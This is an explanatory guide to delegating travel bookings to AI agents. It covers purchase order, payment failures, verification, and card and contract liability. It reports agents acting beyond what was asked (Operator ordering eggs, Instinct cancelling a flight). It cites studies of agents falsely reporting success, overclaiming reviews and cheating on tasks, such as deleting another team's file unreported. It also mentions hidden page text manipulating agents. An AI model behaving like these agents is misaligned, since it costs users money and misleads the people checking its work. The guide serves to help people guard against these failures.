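If the nightly rate rises by 15% between the search and the checkout, three nights cost $586.50 instead of $510. With the same $75 in taxes and fees, the hotel comes to $661.50 and the whole trip to $1,251.50.

| What the agent did first | What the couple can do now | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bought the flights for $590 | Take the room anyway, or give up the flights | $51.50 over budget, or $590 |
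| Went to the hotel checkout | Stop, or look for another room | Nothing |
| Reserved a refundable room before the rise | Buy the flights as planned | Nothing, since the trip still costs $1,175 |

If the agent bought the flights first, the couple might still find another room, but it would have to cost at most $610 in total, or about $178 a night before the same taxes and fees. There may not be a suitable one. Most people would sensibly pay the extra $51.50, though they set the limit to avoid having to do that. With a capped card, they can't pay it until they load more money.

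The safe order also works if the fares rise instead. A 15% increase adds $78 and brings the total to $1,253, so the agent cancels the room and the couple lose only a little time.

American travellers may have more protection than this example suggests. Federal rules require airlines to offer either a free 24-hour hold or free cancellation within 24 hours on tickets bought at least a week before departure. An agent can treat that window as a short reservation, but it helps only if the agent discovers the hotel's new price within those 24 hours. The requirement also covers only tickets bought from the airline, and other sellers may set their own terms.

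Refundable rooms often cost more, so the safe order isn't always free. If there is a 3% chance that the flights fall through, being able to cancel a $585 room is worth about

0.03 × $585 = $17.55

The couple should pay up to that much extra for a refundable rate, even if they have no other reason to want one. They have $25 to spare, so they can just about afford it.

A reservation also carries a risk: if the flights fall through and nobody cancels the room before the deadline, the couple could owe the full $585. A failed payment that would otherwise have cost them nothing can lead to this charge if the agent ends its session without cancelling the room or telling anyone about it.

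### When to buy the flights first

The order should change if the seats are scarcer than the rooms. Suppose only two seats are left at $260, and missing them would be as bad for the couple as losing $150. Reserving a hotel takes the agent ten minutes, and there is a 10% chance that someone else takes the seats in that time. Booking the hotel first therefore costs the couple

0.10 × $150 = $15

on average. There are plenty of rooms, so the chance that the couple end up paying $51.50 over budget for one is only 2% if the agent buys the flights first. That costs them

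0.02 × $51.50 = $1.03

and the flights should come first. On a festival weekend with hourly flights and few rooms, the chances might be 1% for losing the seats and 20% for the dearer room. Booking the hotel first then costs $1.50 and buying the flights first costs $10.30, so the normal order is better.

An agent should let the couple decide whether to make the exception, because buying the flights first carries a small chance of breaking a hard constraint. The numbers are also guesses. A notice that only two seats remain at a fare may be accurate, but such notices are also a well-known way to hurry customers.

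If every remaining room is non-refundable, no order is safe. The agent risks $585 by booking the hotel first and $590 by buying the flights first. These amounts are nearly equal, so it should start with whichever is more likely to disappear. It can also shorten the gap between the two purchases by filling in both checkouts up to the last click before it pays for either.

### Payments that may or may not have gone through

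Sometimes the agent clicks "pay" and the page hangs. The agent then can't tell whether the airline never received the order, rejected the card, or issued the tickets but failed to deliver the confirmation.

*AI Can Plan My International Trip* (2026), a personal blog post, describes a flight payment that ended this way. The writer's first reaction was to curse the website and keep checking the page. It helped to stop clicking, check the email inbox and bank record, give the system time to settle, and then ask the airline whether a ticket existed. The writer doubts that an AI assistant would have known any more, because it can't see inside the airline's order system or the payment company's system and has to work from the same webpage, inbox and bank notification.

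An agent is at least as likely as a person to click again, because software normally retries when a request fails. Retrying is harmless for a search, but a retried payment can go through twice. If 30% of hung payments have succeeded, retrying the flight payment immediately costs the couple an average of 0.3 × $590 = $177 in duplicate tickets, while waiting an hour risks only a higher fare.

Payment software can prevent duplicate charges with an idempotency key, a unique code that the buyer's program attaches to each purchase. If the same key arrives twice, the seller's system returns the original result instead of charging the card again. This works for an agent that connects directly to a seller that supports these keys, but an agent that clicks buttons on a website usually can't supply one.

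The safe order, with the hotel first, also happens to guard against buying the flights twice. Two sets of flights cost $1,180, so an agent that buys the flights first can buy them twice on a card loaded with $1,200. If the couple have already paid $585 for the hotel from that card, only $25 is left after the first set of flights, and the card declines the second. The order doesn't give this protection if the hotel charges nothing until the guests arrive.

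Morgan Lewis notes that an AI concierge's terms may state that no reservation is final until a separate confirmation arrives. An agent should follow the same rule between purchases. Step 3 isn't complete until the hotel has confirmed the room, and the agent shouldn't buy the flights before then.

### Agents that acted when the user only asked

In some reported failures, the agent bought something without being asked to. In February 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator ordered a dozen through Instacart, a grocery delivery service, for a total of $31. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before placing an order, and later acknowledged that this safeguard had failed.

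Fowler had asked for advice, but Operator bought the eggs. They cost little, but the same failure could happen with a flight. The confirmation step depended on the model recognising that it was about to buy something, and nothing outside the model blocked the order. Operator is an old product by now, but even the security check in OpenAI's newer wallet doesn't help if the agent is logged in to a shop that has the user's card on file.

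More recent complaints concern Instinct, a text-message assistant. Skift (2026), a travel trade publication, reported that Instinct can book and rebook trips from a text thread, but that its reliability is the harder test. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) relays two incidents from posts on X. One user asked Instinct to look up a flight's cancellation terms, and it reportedly cancelled the flight before showing what that would cost. Another reported a $200 fee for a restaurant booking he hadn't authorised. The article describes this as a no-show fee in its headline and a cancellation fee in its text.

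This evidence is weak, because each incident rests on one user's post and two posts can't show how often an assistant goes wrong. Both incidents are plausible, though, and they point to a gap in the advice to let agents search freely. Some websites show the cancellation charge only after the customer starts to cancel, so an agent looking up the terms may be one click from cancelling the flight. An agent logged in to the airline's site can therefore do real damage while the user thinks it is only doing research. The couple can reduce this risk by having the agent search while logged out, and by giving it access to existing bookings only when they want one changed.

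The restaurant booking also complicates the safe order. A table usually costs nothing to reserve, so an agent might reserve one first and plan to cancel later if necessary. If cancelling costs $200, the reservation is irreversible even though the agent pays nothing to make it. The agent has to read the cancellation terms before it reserves anything, even when the booking looks free.

### Sellers that refuse agents

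A seller may refuse to deal with an AI agent even when the agent does everything correctly. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines became the first major US carrier to ban outside AI agents from booking or managing its flights, according to *United Airlines bans third-party AI bots from booking flights* (Corry, 2026).

The ban is part of United's contract of carriage, which every passenger accepts with a ticket. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the new clause, which prohibits using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket, or to buy anything else. The definition of an agent covers software that acts even partly on its own, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions." A couple who let an agent buy their tickets would therefore be breaking the contract even if they approved each purchase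 and the payment went through.

It is less clear whether an agent may search for flights. The prohibition doesn't mention searching, but the definition includes software that discovers and searches for United's products. Corry reports that travellers can still use AI to search and compare, as long as a human completes checkout and check-in. Schlappig warns that the wording could also cover tools that look for seats bookable with miles. An agent that fills in United's booking form and leaves the last click to the couple would fit Corry's description but might still violate the contract.

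United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives three reasons for the restriction. Sharing a password with an outside assistant can expose sensitive information. The assistant may also make unintended purchases, change the account or spend the customer's miles. And some automated actions could break federal rules, such as the requirement that a human acknowledge at check-in that the bags contain no banned items like explosives.

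The incidents with Operator and Instinct support United's concern about unintended actions, and its concern about passwords is reasonable for any agent that logs in as the customer. But neither concern justifies so broad a ban. An agent that pays with a token and buys as a guest needs no password, and the check-in rule is a reason to bar agents only from check-in. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst at Atmosphere Research Group, suggests commercial reasons for the ban in the CBS News report excerpted in Slashdot's *United Airlines Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights On Behalf of Travelers* (2026). He thinks United doesn't want another powerful intermediary on top of search engines, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. Flight searches also cost airlines money, and agents make a lot of them.

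Booking through another site may not get around the ban, because United Airlines also plans to restrict agents indirectly, through travel agencies and aggregators. The restriction applies to "unauthorized" agents, so the airline could approve some later. United says companies in banking and retail have taken similar steps and encourages others to consider them, so more refusals are likely.

United has a hub at O'Hare, so this could easily affect the New Orleans trip. The simplest response keeps to the safe order. The agent first reserves the refundable room for $585. The couple then buy the flights themselves in United's app, if the fares and bags total no more than $615. They have to do it soon, because the fare can rise while they are at work.

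Leaving United out of the search without telling the couple would be worse. Suppose United's fare is $260 per person and the next cheapest airline charges $285. The trip then costs $1,225 on the other airline, and the agent would report that nothing fits the budget, even though the couple could have bought a $1,175 trip in a few minutes. An agent should list the sellers it couldn't buy from and any prices it found for them.

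A website's refusal does the most harm when the agent has already made some of the purchases. If it buys flights and then discovers that the hotel's website blocks automated visitors, the couple have the same problem as after a price rise. Opening every checkout before buying anything makes this less likely, but a site can still demand a code from the user's phone at payment. The agent should then hand the page to the user, because trying to pass as a human visitor could get the user's account suspended.

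### What sways the agent's choice

After a price rise or a refusal, the agent goes back to the search results and picks a substitute, often when the couple have stopped watching. Researchers have found that this choice can depend on things the couple don't care about.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tests this with ACES, a simulated online shop. An AI agent looks at the product page, chooses an item and explains its choice. The researchers vary the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels at random, so any consistent change in what the agent buys must come from what they varied. If ten equally good hotels appear in random order, each position on the page should get about 10% of the bookings. If the top position gets 25%, the agent is responding to the layout.

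A product's position on the page strongly affected agents' choices, but different models favoured different positions, and these preferences could change with a new version of the same model. Position still mattered when agents read the products as text instead of looking at a page. Agents tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to favour those the platform endorsed. Models varied widely in how strongly they responded to price and ratings.

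A sponsored label shows only that the seller paid for the placement. If the sponsored room is the cheapest one that meets every condition, an agent that avoids it wastes the couple's money. Favouring endorsed products is more worrying on a booking site, because the site decides which hotels get the badge and may earn more from some than from others.

Sellers can also adapt to the agents. In another ACES experiment, a seller adjusted its product description to suit the AI buyers and gained market share without improving the product. Hotels already write their descriptions to attract people, so they will presumably do the same for agents.

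*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, simulates a market in which customers' agents buy from businesses' agents. A customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them about what it needs, and can negotiate over their offers before it pays. All the models tested strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better one. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search returned the right businesses, but results got much worse as the market grew.

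This is partly the same tendency to stop searching early that COMPASS found. It rarely makes the trip fail for a couple with a hard limit. But an agent might take the first suitable room it finds at $178 a night when an equally good one costs $160, and over three nights the couple would pay $54 more than they needed to.

Both studies used simulated markets and models from 2025, so their figures may not apply to the agents people use now. The more recent *PriceBench* results show that the hotel a user gets depends heavily on the model. ACES found that a new version of a model can favor a different position, so a user can't assume that an agent still chooses the way it did last year.

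The remedy is to have the agent collect every offer it can find within a set time, then have ordinary software filter and rank them, as in the planning systems that use a solver. Position and speed then don't affect the ranking, although they can still affect which offers the agent finds. A user without such a product can ask the agent to search twice, sorting the results by price and then by review score. If the agent picks a different room each time from the same offers, their order is influencing the choice, and the user should look at the list.

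Some pages also contain text meant to make an agent act against its user, for example by treating the seller's words as the user's instructions. The Microsoft researchers tested manipulation as well as ordinary bias, and models differed considerably in how well they resisted manipulation. The couple can't inspect every page their agent reads, but they can limit the harm by having it search without a card or a login. The worst a trick could then do is produce a bad recommendation, because the agent would have no way to spend the $1,200.

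## Checking what was actually booked

After both payments go through, the agent tells the New Orleans couple that it has booked their flights and hotel for $1,175. This message doesn't prove that the bookings exist, because the agent might have sent it even if the hotel's system had dropped the reservation. The best evidence is the supplier record, the booking in the airline's or hotel's own system, which staff at the gate and front desk work from. A confirmation email from the supplier is better evidence than the agent's message, but it shows the booking only as it stood when the supplier sent it.

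### The check for the New Orleans trip

The couple should check the flights first, opening the airline's website or app themselves instead of following a link from the agent, and entering the booking reference and a surname. An airline can hold a reservation without having issued tickets, so they should look for a ticket number for each traveller. They should then look up the room the same way on the hotel's site. If the agent booked through a travel site, the reference from that booking may not work on the hotel's site, and they may have to ask the hotel for its own confirmation number.

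Next they compare each record with their request, using the text they wrote and not the agent's restatement of it.

| Item | What the records should show | A mistake this would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Ticketed flights and a confirmed room | A payment that never became a booking |
| Names | Both travellers, as on their identity documents | A nickname, or one traveller entered twice |
| Dates | Flights on Friday 5 and Monday 8 March 2027, room from 5 to 8 March | The wrong weekend, or two nights instead of three |
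| Times | Landing by 6 p.m. and leaving at noon or later, New Orleans time | A late arrival that the agent converted from UTC wrongly |
| People | Two passengers, and two adults in the room | A room booked for one guest |
| Fare and room type | One checked bag each in both directions, one room for two | Bags on the outbound flight only |
| Cancellation terms | The terms the couple approved, with the hotel's deadline | A non-refundable room |
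| Amount | $590 for flights and bags, $585 for the room with taxes and fees | A fee that the agent left out |

Finally, they add what their card has paid to whatever they still owe. If the hotel charges on arrival, that is

$590 paid + $585 due = $1,175

which is $25 under the limit. If the hotel's record shows only $510, the $75 in taxes and fees is probably still to come. If the airline's record shows no bags on the way home, another $70 could take the total to $1,245. The card statement is worth opening even when both records look right. An agent that bought the flights twice would have created two bookings, each correct on its own, and the couple might notice only the second $590 charge.

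These checks should take less than ten minutes. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), people took a median of 76 seconds to do an unfamiliar task on a normal website. Two lookups and a card statement are three such tasks, so they should take about four minutes, and the comparison might take another four. At $30 an hour, eight minutes cost $4. If 2% of flight bookings are still wrong after approval and the check finds 80% of those, it saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $590 = $9.44 on average. The 2% and 80% are guesses, and the couple save this money only if they find the mistake while they can still cancel, so they should check on the day of purchase.

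If the couple have only two minutes, they should first check the status, dates and names in the airline's record, because they can't undo the flights later and a flight on the wrong date is useless. They should then check the hotel's status and dates, and then the total. Bags can wait, since a missing bag costs only $70. The room type can also wait until the evening, as long as they check it before free cancellation ends.

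### How often "done" is wrong

Even capable agents seldom report failure. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, gave an agent 361 tasks on a desktop computer. It scored 82.9 on average, above the human reference score of 72.4, but it claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. It had a command for declaring failure and never used it. Its reports that a task was complete were right 80.7% of the time. For a weaker agent on the same tasks, the figure was 44.9%.

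The closest evidence on travel comes from the airline tasks in τ²-bench. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,797 runs of these tasks, of which 393 failed. In 45% of the failures, the agent falsely told the customer it had done something, such as changing a reservation or paying a refund. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about one claim in nine was false. Across airline, shop and telecoms tasks, GPT-5.2 made false claims in 13% of its failures. A Qwen model trained to reason at length did so in 79%, and its reasoning tended to conclude wrongly that the action had worked.

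These agents worked for the seller, and newer models may be more honest. Still, letting the customer check the result independently may reduce false claims. The simulated customer could do this in the telecoms tasks, and only 3% of failures there ended in a false claim. Advani treats the link as a hypothesis, because it rests on one type of task that differs from the others in several ways.

A website can mislead an agent too. Yin and colleagues ran 519 tasks on copies of consumer websites, once normally and once with a deliberate fault that a competent person could work around. With one type of fault, the site returned a success message but saved nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked to return an item to a shop, submitted the form, received the false message and stopped without checking the order. Six agents, including ones built on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, failed 70% of the runs with this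 type of fault. Across all the faults, 54–85% of the runs an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the agent.

Those figures are far too pessimistic for an ordinary booking, since the researchers had tampered with every site. Still, the same faults lowered people's first-attempt pass rate by only 10 percentage points, compared with 18 to 28 for the agents. Yin and colleagues suggest that agents should reread the site's stored data before declaring a task finished. A user can ask for something similar: "After paying, reopen each booking on the supplier's site and copy what it shows." Yin and colleagues didn't test such an instruction, so it should add to the couple's own check, not replace it.

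The supplier's record can't confirm an agent's claims about how it worked, such as "I compared all thirty hotels and this was the cheapest." *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested the honesty of such claims by asking 12 models to review every file in a folder. The agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, they claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 runs out of 100 and falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53. The test was lenient, because reading a single distinctive line counted as opening a file.

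Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that had opened every file. That result comes from file review, but COMPASS found that booking agents also stop early. A user who wants to check the agent's claim can repeat the hotel search, sort by price and see whether a cheaper suitable room appears.

Many false reports probably start with a step that did work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false reports from programming jobs. In 56 claims, the agent took an intermediate result as proof of the final one. A booking agent would make the same mistake if it saw that the card payment had succeeded and concluded that the airline had issued the tickets.

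### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

An agent can also cut corners to make a job look finished. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

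Cheating here means taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that undermines that goal, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

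Suppose the airline in the New Orleans job charges for bags in each direction, so the trip costs $1,245. An agent could remove the bags from the flight home, breaking another condition of the job, and report a total of $1,175, which is within budget. The airline's record would show that the bags were missing, but the agent's message might not.

The cheating rates can't be used to estimate the share of bad bookings, because an agent that never cheats can still pick the wrong weekend by mistake. An ordinary booking may also offer fewer shortcuts than the test scenarios did. The results are more useful for choosing between products, if the company discloses which model it uses. A gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to be noise, but a gap of two or three points could be. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Knowing the developer isn't enough,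 since Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

### Leaving part of the check to software

A rule-based checker that tests a plan before purchase can also do much of the couple's comparison afterwards, if the airline and hotel provide the booking as structured data, with a labelled field for each date and price.

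In *OpenComputer* (2026), fixed rules matched human judgments of 120 completed computer tasks more closely than a language model did. The rules used the exact data the application had stored, while the model judged from a partial view of what the agent had done. But these rules need data a program can read, and many small hotels offer only a web page or a phone number.

For those, a second model can read the page. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built at Microsoft for web tasks. It writes a list of criteria from the user's request before it sees any of the agent's work, so it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, and gives them priority over the agent's claims. A separate pass looks for extras the user didn't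 request, such as a warranty added to the basket.

Results for different checkers vary enormously:

| Checker | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules in *OpenComputer* | Data stored by the application | Agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks |
| Model judge in *OpenComputer* | Evidence from the agent's run | Agreed with people on 95 of 120 tasks |
| WebVoyager's judge, tested by Rosset and colleagues | Screenshots and the agent's final answer | Passed at least 45% of failed runs |
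| WebJudge, tested by Rosset and colleagues | Selected screenshots and the list of actions | Passed at least 22% of failed runs |
| New checker by Rosset and colleagues | Screenshots for each criterion, actions and final answer | Passed 1–8% of failed runs |
| Best model judge tested by Advani | Transcript without the closing message | Found 13% of false successes when flagging 10% of runs |

If 10 bookings in 100 are wrong, a checker that passes 45% of failures misses four or five of them on average, while the new Microsoft checker misses fewer than one. The older checkers also ran on older models, though Rosset and colleagues credit the improvement to the new checker's design.

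The method in the last row of the table is close to useless, because flagging 10% of runs at random would find 10% of the false successes. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They treated confident closing language as a sign of success, but that language is also common in false claims. A simple program trained on word patterns found 72% of the false successes when it flagged the same share of runs, but half its alarms were false and it did much worse when moved from airline tasks to shop tasks.

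Choosing what the second model reads therefore matters more than having one. The model should get the New Orleans couple's original request and the supplier record, without the agent's summary. It also needs to know which conditions are strict. Rosset and colleagues assumed that most users would forgive small departures, such as booking a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy, and designed their checker to do the same, but the couple might not forgive a total of $1,205.

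#### Mistakes that both models make

A second model helps only when it doesn't make the same mistake as the agent. Suppose the agent misreads "under $1,200" as a limit per person in 5% of requests. If the checker misreads it equally often but independently, both get it wrong in one request out of 400. If the checker repeats half of the agent's misreadings, both get it wrong in one out of 40, and the couple get two confirmations that the trip is within budget.

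AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, more so when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Choosing a checker from another company is sensible but may not help much. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs from 15 open models and found that mixing model families lowered the correlation between errors but did not reduce the pairs' shared tendency to accept the same false claims. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Fixed rules avoid this problem for dates and sums, provided a person has confirmed what the rules should test.

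#### Logs and screenshots

A log of the agent's steps can reveal problems that the supplier record can't. The agent may have made the correct booking but skipped a confirmation step or shared a passport number with a seller unnecessarily. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) looked for such problems in airline and shop tasks with three models, including GPT-5. Advani reports that 27–78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes broke a required procedure. A saved log may also help in a dispute over who caused a mistake.

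Logs can contain doubts that the agent leaves out of its report. Kumar and colleagues tested an agent that, in one failed run, wrote that it should declare the task infeasible and then marked it as done. Phrases such as "not working" or "different approach" appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and 131 of the 290 successful ones. Runs with such phrases failed 31% of the time, compared with 7% for runs without them. The phrases are enough to decide which bookings to check first, but most runs that contained them succeeded.

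A screenshot of a page with the word "confirmed" proves only that the page displayed the word, and the faulty sites in the study by Yin and colleagues would have displayed it too. Kumar and colleagues found that a model was ineffective at judging success from a single screenshot. Screenshots are most useful for recording details that might change later, such as the cancellation terms at the time of purchase.

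#### Sampling for people who delegate often

An office manager whose agent places 60 orders a month can't spend eight minutes on each. A reasonable plan is to check every expensive or irreversible order, let software compare the rest with the requests, and examine a random sample by hand. The sample has to be random because an agent that picked the orders could leave out the bad ones.

Suppose 3 of the 60 orders are wrong and the manager examines 12. The sample has about a 49% chance of including at least one wrong order. Over six such months the chance rises to 98%, so the manager will almost certainly learn that the agent has a problem, but four fifths of the wrong orders will have gone unexamined. Sampling measures an agent's error rate but does little to catch a mistake in any single purchase, so it doesn't suit a couple who book four trips a year.

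### What still needs a person

A rule can check any condition that depends only on a value in a record, but it often can't determine whether the trip suits the people taking it, even when it seems to cover that.

| A rule can check | A person has to judge |
|---|---|
| The hotel is within a mile of the French Quarter | Whether they would be happy to walk that mile at night |
| The review score is at least 8.0 | Whether the complaints concern things they mind, such as noise |
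| The hotel lists a lift | Whether there are steps between the street and the lift |
| The flight leaves at noon or later | Whether they can get there on time without rushing |
| The room sleeps two | Whether one double bed suits these two people |

A model can help with the right-hand column by searching the reviews for mentions of stairs or noise, as long as it quotes the reviews so the couple can judge for themselves. But somebody has to tell it that one traveller sleeps badly.

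Accessibility needs the most care, since a listed facility may be no use to the guest. If one of the New Orleans travellers uses a wheelchair, the couple should phone the hotel before free cancellation ends. They should ask about the entrance, the width of the bathroom door and whether the hotel has assigned them an accessible room or only noted a request for one.

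## Undoing a wrong booking and deciding who pays

On the evening of the purchase, the New Orleans couple open the airline's record and find flights for Friday 12 March instead of 5 March. The tickets cost $590 with bags. If the agent bought them from the airline that afternoon, the couple can probably get a full refund. Had they found the mistake two days later, they might have had to argue with four companies about who pays.

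### What to do, in order

1. Stop the agent. Pause it and remove its access to the card, the airline account and any bank login.
2. Save the request as written, the agent's log, any approval prompt, the confirmations and the cancellation terms.
3. Use free cancellation, starting with whichever window closes first.
4. Ask the supplier for a change, a credit or a refund.
5. Claim the remaining loss from the company that provides the agent.
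6. Dispute the charge with the card issuer, if there are grounds for it.

Having the agent repair its own mistake is risky, because an agent that has confused two weekends could cancel the wrong booking. It is important to save the evidence before cancelling, because some sites remove cancelled bookings from view.

The couple should also check fares for the right weekend before they cancel anything. If those flights now cost $400 each, the couple might prefer to travel on 12 March and move the refundable room instead.

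Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* gives a similar list from Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-verification company Nametag, but begins with the bank. That order is right if a thief is using the card. If the agent booked the wrong date, it is better to start with the airline, which can fix it in minutes. A card dispute may take weeks, and the airline may cancel the tickets in the meantime.

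### Cancellation windows

The US rule is in section 259.5 of the Department of Transportation's regulations. The couple easily meet its one-week condition, because their booking deadline is seven weeks before departure. But an airline that offers free holds instead of free cancellation doesn't have to refund a ticket the agent has already paid for. The rule also gives no right to a free change, so if the fare for the right weekend has risen from $260 to $300, cancelling and rebooking costs the couple an extra $80.

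The 24 hours start when the agent books, not when the couple read its report. If the agent buys at 2 a.m. and sends a summary at 8 a.m., a quarter of that time has already passed, so it should notify the couple as soon as it pays.

The EU and the UK have no general equivalent. Their consumer laws let people withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover passenger transport or hotel rooms booked for specific dates. European rules on cancelled flights apply when the airline cancels, so they don't help a passenger who has the wrong ticket. A couple flying from Paris to Rome therefore depend on whatever the airline offers, and have more reason to approve the flights before the agent pays.

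### Whether a wrong purchase counts as authorised

Once the windows have closed, the couple's rights against their bank depend largely on whether the payment was authorised. US law usually limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised card payment to $50 if they report it promptly, and the card networks often waive that amount. If the payment was authorised, the couple normally owe all of it. Lawmakers wrote these rules with thieves and careless relatives in mind, so it is somewhat unclear how they apply to software.

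| What went wrong | New Orleans example | US debit or prepaid card | US credit card | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | Flights for 12 March | Probably authorised | Probably authorised | Authorised if the couple confirmed the payment |
| The agent passed a stated limit | A total of $1,251.50 | Probably authorised | Probably authorised, but easier to contest | The same, with a possible refund if they never confirmed the sum |
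| Someone manipulated the agent | A payment to a fake hotel | Unclear | Unclear, but the couple can dispute a room they never got | Unclear |

#### Debit and prepaid cards in the US

Regulation E covers electronic payments from consumer accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer gets no benefit (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*). The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that this person's permission has ended. If a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, the official commentary makes the consumer fully liable.

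By that reasoning, the couple would have to pay for both the wrong weekend and the overspend. But a "person" in the regulation is a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could still hold the couple liable, either by treating the agent as their tool, so that they made the payment themselves, or by treating the agent's provider as the person to whom they gave the card.

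Cardholders' best counterargument is probably that they never gave anyone the card, since a wallet such as OpenAI's hides the number from the agent. But that wallet also requires them to approve each payment, which makes it hard to claim that the agent lacked authority.

#### Credit cards in the US

Regulation Z has a looser test for credit cards. Under LegalFix's text of *§ 226.12*, use is unauthorised if the person had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority for such use" and the cardholder received no benefit. The test does not automatically exclude use by someone the cardholder gave the card to. The phrase "for such use" leaves room to argue that an agent with permission to spend $1,200 had no authority for the $51.50 it spent beyond that.

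That argument is difficult to make because apparent authority depends on how things looked to others, and the hotel saw a valid card and an ordinary order. An Alabama appeals court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *Martin v. American Express*. Martin had lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500. The associate spent about $5,300, and the court held that none of it was unauthorised, because Martin had let him use the card. The couple also slept in the room, so they would have to explain why it was of no benefit to them.

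Credit card users can also dispute a charge for something the seller didn't deliver as agreed, if they write to the issuer within 60 days of the statement. This doesn't cover the wrong weekend, since the airline will fly the couple on the date the agent ordered. The card networks also have no dispute category for an agent that ordered the wrong thing. Chargeflow's *User Consent in Agentic Payments*, a guide from a company that fights disputes for merchants, lists the codes that apply to agent purchases, and they are the standard ones for problems such as fraud and goods that don't match their description.

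A credit card is still the better choice for an agent because of these dispute rights. A prepaid card with $1,200 on it caps the loss, but it generally falls under Regulation E, which gives weaker dispute rights. A virtual card number with a spending limit, linked to a credit account, gives the couple both the cap and the stronger rights.

#### The EU and the UK

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK regulations based on it, a payment is authorised if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If a payment was unauthorised, the payer normally loses at most €50 (£35 in the UK), unless they were fraudulent or grossly negligent. A bank's record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

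Most online payments also require a security check tied to the exact amount and payee. A couple who confirm a £590 payment to an airline have consented to it, even if the ticket is for the wrong date. Neither text says whether telling an agent "book it" counts as consent to each payment the agent later makes on its own.

One provision might help with an overspend. A payer who authorised a payment through the seller without knowing the exact amount can ask for a refund within eight weeks if the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. This usually applies to hotels and car hire firms. A standing permission for an agent could also qualify, and a written budget would be good evidence of what the user expected. The provision doesn't help someone who has confirmed the final sum.

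#### When someone has manipulated the agent

Suppose hidden text on a web page tricks the agent into revealing the card number, and a thief uses the number to spend $600. In the US, the thief's spending is unauthorised. OBA's *Reg E FAQs*, a guide for banks, reports the federal regulator's view that unauthorised transfers include those made by someone who obtained the card or code through fraud.

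If the hidden text persuades the agent to pay $600 to a fake hotel, the agent pays with access the couple gave it, and the thief never uses the card. The couple could argue that the thief started the payment through the agent and that they gained nothing from it. The bank could reply that they chose to give the agent access. Regulation E doesn't settle which side is right. With a credit card, the couple could make the simpler complaint that the hotel never provided a room. Britain's compulsory refund scheme for people tricked into making bank transfers doesn't cover card payments.

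### Whether the couple can undo the contract

Another option is to cancel the purchase under contract law instead of reversing the payment. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, has a section on errors made in dealing with automated systems. PocketLaw's *Change or error in transmission of electronic record* gives Michigan's version. Under it, an individual who makes an error in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person" can void the result if the system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must report the mistake promptly and can't have used what they bought. Under the Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. EFFECT OF CHANGE OR ERROR*, a contract can't take this protection away.

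The section was meant for someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website. In the New Orleans case, the airline's website is the other party's electronic agent, but the couple's own agent typed the wrong date. To use the rule, the couple would have to argue that their agent's error counts as theirs. Even then, nearly every airline displays the dates for review before payment, so the site did provide a chance to correct them. The argument is stronger if a site sells tickets directly to agents without a confirmation step.

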